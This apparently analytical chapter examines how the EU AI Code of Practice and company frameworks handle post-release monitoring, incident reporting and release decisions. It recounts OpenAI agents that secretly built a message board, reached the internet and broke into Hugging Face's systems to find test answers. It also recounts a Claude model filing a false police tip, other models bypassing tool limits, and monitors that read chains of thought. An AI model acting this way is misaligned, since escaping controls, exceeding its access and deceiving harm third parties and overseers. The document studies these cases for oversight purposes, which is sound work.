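Under Measure 3.5, a developer gathers evidence from a model's release until its withdrawal on whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The developer must also make its best efforts to gather evidence for its forecasts of when a model will reach the next threshold. If it runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model in those products too.

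User reports are the simplest source of evidence. The Code suggests feedback forms, anonymous channels and regular conversations with the people a model affects. These methods work best for harm that someone can see and wants to report. A person who gets a model's help with a weapon will not report it, and a fraud victim may never know that the fraudster used AI.

Developers can also study usage records in ways that protect users' privacy, for example by analysing metadata instead of reading whole conversations. Random samples work well for measuring common behaviour. If 5% of conversations concern medical advice, a sample of 10,000 will usually give a figure within half a percentage point of that. But a random sample can easily miss rare misuse. If a criminal group has 200 conversations with a model and the developer examines one conversation in every 1,000, the chance that the sample includes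 any of the group's conversations is about 18% (1 − 0.999^200).

Developers need threat intelligence to find rare misuse. Investigators follow suspicious activity across many accounts and compare it with outside evidence, such as known malware and posts in public forums. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for cyber attacks, biological misuse and attempts to copy its models' abilities. Anthropic plans to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human help. At first, the system would cover only possible cyber attacks on some of the company's products.

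Anthropic's September 2026 account of suspected biological misuse illustrates that even good investigations leave large gaps. It is uncertain what the researchers intended, and a list of operations disrupted over nine months cannot show how many others went unnoticed, on Anthropic's services or elsewhere. The account is evidence that people bring potentially dangerous biology work to these models, but it does not measure how often they do so or how much the models help.

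Investigators also need records that go back far enough, because keeping conversations for longer makes it easier to connect messages that an attacker sends over several months. In March 2026, Anthropic completed an internal study of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and it has since begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models. Longer retention also exposes ordinary users to more harm if someone steals the data, so a developer should be able to justify how long it keeps it.

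Bug bounties remain useful after release because attackers keep learning. A rise in successful attacks on an unchanged filter suggests that the developer's earlier estimate of the filter's strength is out of date.

The Code is most specific about access for outside researchers. A developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released models, including any chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not say how many evaluators are adequate. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. If evaluators find a weakness, the developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

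### How firmly developers promise to reassess

Many developers state in their policies when and how often they will test their models. METR lists this as a common element of such policies, with tests during training, before release and after release. The commitments vary in strength, and OpenAI's governance framework is looser than the Code in several places.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's governance framework |
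|---|---|---|
| Light tests | The developer "will" run them at trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Trigger points | Examples include dates, training compute, stages of development and access to tools | Examples are an updated model and a reason to believe the risk has materially changed |
| Every six months | Send an updated Model Report, with exceptions | Decide whether to update the Model Report |
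| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, tendencies or access to tools | No material change in capabilities |
| Internal use | Continuous assessment throughout the model's life | Covered "in some cases", for risks from a model getting round oversight |

The promise on light tests is the weakest of these. Developers run light tests to find out whether a model's risk has changed, so a developer that waits until it has reason to suspect a change may miss unexpected ones. The exception for unchanged models is also too broad, because a model could become less honest or gain access to new tools without any material change in its capabilities. The full framework that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may be stricter.

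OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is firmer in requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold while being developed, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Since the summer, OpenAI has also gone well beyond the wording of its governance framework. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and in August it was holding back its largest planned run while it studied smaller ones.

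Anthropic has moved away from firm numerical triggers. Its 2025 policy specified when a new round of thorough testing was due, so an outsider who knew the effective compute could have checked whether Anthropic was late. The current roadmap gives dates for improvements in monitoring, but these are goals that Anthropic can revise. Anthropic publishes a record of its changes, including a decision in May to delay one security project by four and a half months to concentrate on another.

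The choice of words has legal consequences because California's law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. A company that says it "may" run a test can skip the test without violating the framework. OpenAI could make its current practice much easier to enforce by writing its monitoring coverage and a minimum testing schedule into the governance framework.

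## Detecting, reporting and learning from incidents

Monitoring sometimes uncovers events that caused damage or nearly did. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

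The difference between a near miss and a serious incident is often luck. In July 2026, OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If the post had contained working passwords for a hospital, the escape could have become a serious incident. The Code doesn't require developers to report each near miss, but they must take near misses into account when they identify risks.

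### What the developer must record

Under Commitment 9, a developer tracks, documents and reports serious incidents throughout a model's life. Much of this work has to happen before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information is usually scattered across teams and systems, and someone may overwrite it before anyone knows it matters. If a developer deletes its test logs after 30 days and learns of an incident after 70, it may never find the cause.

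The developer must also look beyond its own records, to police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It tells customers, users and other outsiders how to report an incident to it or to the authorities. Measure 9.2 lists what it must then document and report, as far as it knows:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it, directly or indirectly;
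4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows how the model was involved;
6. what the developer has done or intends to do about it;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The chain of events differs from the root cause. In a fraud, the chain might run from a stolen account to a convincing message to a bank transfer. The root cause is the reason the model wrote the message, perhaps that the filter did not check the language it was written in. The developer keeps all these records for at least five years. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less likely to advise against it.

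### Reporting deadlines

| Rules | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| The Code | A death | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
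| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's reporting deadlines seem to depend more on urgency than on severity. A cyber attack may still be spreading, so an early warning can protect others, whereas a report of a death usually comes too late to help the victim.

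The Code's reporting deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A reasonable suspicion is enough to create the duty to report, so the developer cannot wait for proof. But a developer that monitors poorly can take months to notice an incident and still meet every deadline.

Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that its model carried out a serious cyber attack, resolves the incident on day 75, and sends each report on the last permitted day:

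- **Day 3:** report to New York, if the attack is a critical safety incident there.
- **Day 5:** initial report to the AI Office, covering the first seven items.
- **Day 15:** report to California, if the attack is a critical safety incident there.
- **Day 33:** first intermediate report, four weeks after the initial one.
- **Day 61:** second intermediate report.
- **Day 75:** the developer resolves the incident, so the four-weekly reports stop.
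- **Day 135:** final report, with all nine items, 60 days after resolution.

The AI Office might not receive a full account of the root cause until day 135. Intermediate reports must include it only if the developer already has it. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm where possible and has taken steps to assess and reduce the risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it has met these conditions.

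### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents running on these models began leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet, although OpenAI had disabled both for many of their tasks. An internal team noticed this in late May.

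On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the internal service they were using. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and rebuilt the service. The people leading the response did not know that the agents had built a message board, or how significant it was. OpenAI then resumed its cyber tests.

Within days, the agents were back online and communicating again. From 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to a difficult test of hacking skill. They obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

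#### What a framework should have caught

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

The late May observation was a better chance to prevent the break-in, and acting on it required no new technology. Unauthorised internet access by a model with strong hacking skills is a near miss. A working framework would have required someone to reassess the model before it took another cyber test. Instead, in July OpenAI treated the problem as a server fault, repaired the server and returned the model to the tasks that had given it an incentive to cheat.

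The test itself also contained a warning, since 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents that found the message board declined to join in. OpenAI now trains its models to identify a broken or impossible task and stop safely.

#### Reporting and consequences

Under the Code, a developer has five days to report a serious cyber attack by a model. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the break-in to its models, so its initial report would have been due by 25 July if the Act covers the incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. It generally requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, but it also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not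 happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it to California would probably have depended on whether the agents' conduct counted as this kind of deception.

The incident changed how OpenAI assessed its risks. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", quarantined the main model involved, extended its monitoring and delayed some training. It also set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. As Constantin reported, OpenAI concluded that the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

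OpenAI's disclosure also helped a competitor: it prompted the July search in which Anthropic discovered its own break-ins, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Anthropic and the false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different set of events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had run commands on outside servers, reached restricted data, bypassed limits on a web tool and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

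The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in 2025. It had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to recall someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

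Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, after 72 days. The police say Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to them.

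#### A near miss that nobody was looking for

A framework that covered ordinary web use should have prevented this or caught it quickly. A developer can block form submissions during tests, or at least have a person review them each day, without needing to know why the model attempted them.

A search based on past incidents can easily miss new kinds. That summer, after the break-ins, Anthropic scanned recent tests of unreleased models for escapes from their test environments and for faults in those environments. The Haiku 4.5 incident fell outside this search because the model was already on the market and its task gave it access to live websites, so it had nothing to escape from.

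The tip was probably not reportable under the Code or California's law, because it led to no serious harm. But it does look like a near miss, because if the police had believed it, they could have wasted time on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. Some other cases are harder to classify. Running commands on someone else's server is a cybersecurity breach, but the Code does not define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious", so the developer has to judge.

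Even if the tip had been reportable within 15 days, Anthropic would have met the deadline by telling the authorities by 13 October. The long delay came before the 15-day period began.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training and moving internal agents to centrally managed systems. These changes to its safeguards are substantial, but its next Risk Report will have to show whether they alter its estimate of the risk. The August report relied partly on the argument that if a misaligned model made several attempts at harm, Anthropic would notice at least one and respond. Haiku's tip was not an attempt at sabotage, and Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content. But Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the tip, which the model had made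 no known effort to hide, and this delay weakens the argument.

### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The European investigation concerns the summer break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, not the police tip. The AI Office sent its requests for information in October, after it found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations, Stanciuc reported.

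If the Commission opens the formal investigations it is reportedly preparing, the main legal obstacle will be the Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers these tests, a developer would not have to tell the AI Office about a break-in by an unreleased model, however serious.

One reply is that Article 55's duty to assess risks from development would mean little if the exemption covered everything before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much here, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these models were supposed to stay in the laboratory.

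Another reply is that the exemption may not cover every model that took part. It fits the internal research model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in fairly well. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI (2026) distinguished it from the "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily describe its conduct as research before release. The Commission's case is therefore probably stronger for Sol than for the internal model.

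An exemption for research is reasonable when experiments stay in the laboratory, since a regulator has little reason to supervise every failed prototype. The exemption makes much less sense once a prototype has broken into another company's systems, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale.

### How incident handling fails

One common weakness is defining "incident" too narrowly. A company that investigates only the events it must legally report will ignore most near misses. OpenAI's incident response plan avoids this by using a broad definition and having staff decide separately whether the law requires a report. But a broad internal definition does not ensure that anyone outside the company learns of an incident. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a security test, and Google disclosed this only after the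 Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny. Google says that the model stopped each time.

Late detection is harder to fix, because developers cannot know in advance what to search for. They can measure it by planting examples of misbehaviour and timing how quickly staff and monitors find them. A developer could also publish the delay between each real incident and its discovery. Anthropic took 72 days to learn of the police tip, and the police learned of it 9 days later, so faster reporting would have made little difference.

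Finally, the people who assess risk may never hear about an incident, although the Code treats incidents as a possible reason to review the whole framework. OpenAI's governance framework is weaker on this point. It lists incident investigations among the sources for risk assessments "if applicable", and says the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI could require the team that assesses a model's risk to review every incident involving it before testing resumes. In July, reviewers following that rule might have connected the crashed server with what another team had seen in May.

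Risk assessors can also run experiments based on an incident. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation, so a fairly reassuring explanation was that they believed the targets were not real. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour, and correcting the instructions would not be enough to prevent it.

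## Deciding whether a model may go ahead

Developers use test results, risk estimates and incident reports to decide whether to continue with a model. Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, they may keep developing a model, sell it or use it only if they judge each separate risk and the overall risk to be acceptable.

Developers need a limit on overall risk as well as on the risk from each source. Suppose a developer accepts up to a 1% chance a year of catastrophe from any one source, and estimates each of the four compulsory risks at 0.9%. Each risk is within the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is about 3.6% a year (1 − 0.991^4).

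If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It withholds the model, restricts it (for instance through its licence) or withdraws it, as necessary. It then adds safeguards or security and repeats the whole assessment, which can show whether the new safeguards work and whether they have created another route to harm. For example, attackers might steal accounts from a vetted-access scheme. The same duties apply when the developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

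The developer must explain the decision in its Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, it also lists the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. A developer that accepts a model because nobody has found a universal jailbreak of its filters should therefore state that finding one would reopen the decision.

### What the safety margin must allow for

The Code has no fixed size for the safety margin, but it requires the margin to suit the risk and to take account of three kinds of error and change:

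- The source of the risk may change, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, because someone gets round them, switches them off or turns them against their purpose.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model scores 30%. When outsiders retested the previous model with better tools, its score rose by 6 points, so the developer adds 6 to the new model's score. It adds another 8 for improvements it expects before the next full assessment, and 4 for chance variation in the test. The adjusted score is 48%, just under the threshold. If the outsiders had raised the previous model's score by 10 points instead of 6, the adjusted score would be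 52%, and the developer would have to treat the new model as having crossed the threshold.

Adding every allowance in full is cautious, since they are unlikely to all be needed at once. Test results for safeguards need a similar discount. If a filter stops 95% of attacks in tests but the developer plans on 85%, the share it expects to get through triples, from 5% to 15%. A discount this large can be reasonable because safeguards are not always running. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, for example, were off for its contractors for months.

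### Who decides

Developers may arrange the Code's four risk roles in their own way, but under Commitment 8 the following arrangement counts as adequate:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, such as its risk or audit committee.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
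- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit or someone similar, who tells the board whether the whole system is adequate.

The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also calls for a healthy risk culture, one sign of which is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The Code does not specify who makes the final decision.

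Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. However, both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

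Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal specialists advises on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind has been less specific. Its February 2025 framework left approval of its response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three internal councils as examples, including its AGI Safety Council. The company has since revised the framework.

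At Anthropic and OpenAI, the person with most responsibility for the company's commercial success also makes or shares the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. The Code allows this, and somebody has to weigh the benefits of a launch against its risks. But this arrangement makes the other roles more important, because a board that learns of a release afterwards can do little except withdraw the model. With little extra burden, Anthropic could require its board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, as Williams and Freund suggest.

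### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers often have to decide before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could give a novice serious help with a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so it activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

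The reasoning is based on the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If the model was in fact below the threshold, Anthropic had spent money on security and blocked some harmless biology questions, but it could relax the protections later. Releasing a model above the threshold without those protections might have given an attacker help that nobody could take back. Anthropic could take this precaution while still uncertain because it already had suitable filters to switch on. A developer with no such safeguards ready has only the much more expensive option of holding the model back.

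### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI came close to that position in the summer of 2026 because its Preparedness Framework requires it to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

#### The partial pause in August

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model Astra, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued the rest.

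Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as having specified the safeguards. If the controls OpenAI listed on 7 August were the standard, it had to stop only the work that fell short of them. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until the standard was complete. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the Hugging Face break-in, had started to implement them, and still had a significant number of Astra workloads paused. That suggests the standard was still incomplete while some development continued. In OpenAI's favour, it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and it treated that possibility almost as seriously as a finding.

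OpenAI paused training for two weeks because of the break-in, which did not involve Astra. The pause covered some of Astra's training, but it was not part of this response.

OpenAI held back a larger training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when it restarted the run with new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The framework permits this if the safeguards were adequate, but outsiders had only OpenAI's word that they were.

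#### The Critical finding

On 1 September, OpenAI published its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. During the test, it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

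Experts then tested the model against well-protected software. Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The published examples cover a browser and an operating system, which is hardly "many", and experts led the assessment. The second requires the model to carry out new attack strategies from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI could have used the wording of either condition to argue that Astra fell just short, but it chose the more cautious conclusion. It followed its rule most convincingly at this step.

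#### The release

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for the model to be released. It considered both the danger of people using the model for attacks and the danger of the model taking unauthorised action by itself.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for Sol. An attacker with ten independent attempts would still get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), so preventing misuse also depends heavily on the filters and account monitoring behind them. OpenAI tested for unauthorised action with traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These tests are good evidence about the kind of failure that had just happened, but weaker evidence about other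 kinds.

OpenAI reached its conclusion while a new round of red-teaming was still under way. Waiting for the results would have been sounder, although OpenAI could still have changed its mind before the release.

OpenAI also limited who could use the model for advanced cyber work. A small group of testers would get access first, followed by defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a model with deliberately cautious safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while tasks run by software connected directly to the model would stop. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

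Restricting a model in this way is one of the measures the Code lists, and a safeguard that blocks too much is a kind of safety margin. But the framework attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize". Although an outsider can check whether OpenAI paused, tested and restricted the model, only OpenAI was in a position to judge whether the remaining risk was low enough.

### Anthropic's delay in November

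In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better weight security and alignment than the company then had. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

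The company also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. They estimate that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it for as long as AI was taking over AI research, would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of wide distributions, and the comparison is between a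 single delay and a rule that applies to every new model.

The forecast measures how much extra time the delay gives the world before dangerous capabilities arrive, which was not the delay's main purpose. If six weeks of security work prevents thieves from stealing Anthropic's new model, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day as they would have without it. But six weeks is short for that work. Anthropic's target for most of its planned security improvements is 1 July 2027, about six months after the postponed training is due to start.

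Anthropic's policy did not require the delay. In it, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its promises do not cover. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. A voluntary delay shows what a company was willing to do once, but rivals and regulators cannot tell from it when the company will delay again.

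### Whether rivals justify accepting more risk

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), developers might all be better off if everyone slowed down, but any developer that slows down alone falls behind. Some frameworks therefore let a developer relax its own rules in response to what other developers do.

#### The clauses

The adjustment clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's published case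 for Astra did not rely on this clause.

Williams and Freund recount how Anthropic widened its exception. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 the company could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause and replaced it with narrower promises that depend on its competitors.

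| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
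| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers what may be the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic may proceed even if it considers the risk from the whole industry high. If it relies on the comparison with rivals, it must publish its analysis of them, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation.

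*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic may therefore soon have a "highly capable" model, which is half of the condition in the first row of the table. The other half is a clear lead, but Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic has no clear lead and the promise to delay does not apply.

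#### When the argument works

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would leave the least careful developers to set the pace and would cost it the ability to do safety research. For misuse, part of this comes down to arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people want help with an attack and divide equally between two models. The careful developer's safeguards fail for 5% of them and the careless one's for 20%:

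Both models available: 500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.20 = 125 people get help
Careful model withdrawn, 80% of its attackers switch: 900 × 0.20 = 180
Careful model withdrawn, 10% of its attackers switch: 550 × 0.20 = 110

With these invented figures, withdrawal does harm if more than a quarter of the attackers switch. The argument can therefore be correct, but a developer that relies on it needs evidence about how many attackers would switch, how capable the rival's model is and how often its safeguards fail. The argument also applies only if the rival's model already exists, because a developer that is first to reach a dangerous capability gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

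The same calculation does not apply to loss of control. If a model might sabotage its developer's safety research, a second company with a similar model adds another chance of disaster and does not make the first model any safer.

Comparison with rivals also fails when every developer uses it. For example, five developers might each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, in a society that would accept one point in total. Each could truthfully object that if it alone stopped, the total would still be two points, twice the acceptable level. If all five reason this way, none stops and the total stays at two and a half points.

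#### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. They think it was better for Anthropic to drop its promise openly than to keep it and then use the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that paused would send a far stronger warning than one that reported a high risk and carried on, and might prompt governments to act. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for regulation harder than it was in early 2026. Amodei partly meets this last point in his November essay, where he calls for a government power to block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk.

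Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. Even these critics therefore give some weight to a rival's actions. They differ from Amodei mainly over the order of the steps and how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. They expect this to take many years, far longer than the American lead.

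In 2026, OpenAI paused important training for two weeks and Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks, without an agreement between them. This counts against the strongest version of the rivals argument, since leading developers can evidently delay by weeks. The argument is much stronger for a delay of a year, which a developer might not survive.

#### No exception in the Code

Measure 4.2 does not allow a signatory whose model poses an unacceptable risk to proceed on the grounds that a competitor will. In Europe, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore cannot rely on their own competitor clauses alone to justify proceeding with such a model.

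Rivals can still affect the result indirectly. The Code is concerned with risks "stemming from the model", and developers measure misuse partly by uplift. Once a competitor has released an equally capable model with no safeguards, a second such model adds less uplift, so its developer can reasonably estimate a lower risk. A forecast that a competitor will release one next year doesn't justify a lower estimate, because it doesn't change what people can do today. Developers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one could try to include a comparison with rivals. It would then have to justify to the AI Office why the risk would remain acceptable under a limit that rises whenever a competitor is careless.

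## Recording the evidence and having outsiders check it

Each developer sets its own limit on risk, so outsiders need to see its evidence to judge whether it kept to that limit. Under Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the developer sets out this evidence in a Model Report for the AI Office. Commitment 10 covers the records the developer must keep and the summaries it must publish.

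### What a Model Report contains

The developer first justifies going ahead, including its safety margin and the conditions that would reopen the decision. It also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The rest of the report gives a reader the means to dispute that decision:

- a description of the model, its versions and its expected uses, including any use in building or supervising other models;
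- the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
- the developer's estimate of each risk, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model at its full ability;
- all test results that bear on the risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any comparison with people;
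- the safeguards and their limitations, and the security measures and the attackers they should stop;
- reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows;
- an outline of the next six months: how the developer intends to improve the model, how later models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans.

For Astra, the six-month outline would have to cover the large training run for future versions that OpenAI restarted in August.

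The developer must also report discoveries that change how others should assess or reduce risk, such as a much cheaper training method or a model whose chain of thought is harder for people to read. OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's probably counts as such a discovery, because many monitoring systems rely on the chain of thought.

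#### Five random samples

For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the developer from picking flattering examples. Five samples may be enough to show that a task is unrealistic or that the grading is too generous.

Five random samples are unlikely to reveal rare misbehaviour. If a model deceives its testers in 1% of runs, five samples have about a 5% chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.99^5). Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if the random selection missed it.

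### Deadlines, redactions and records

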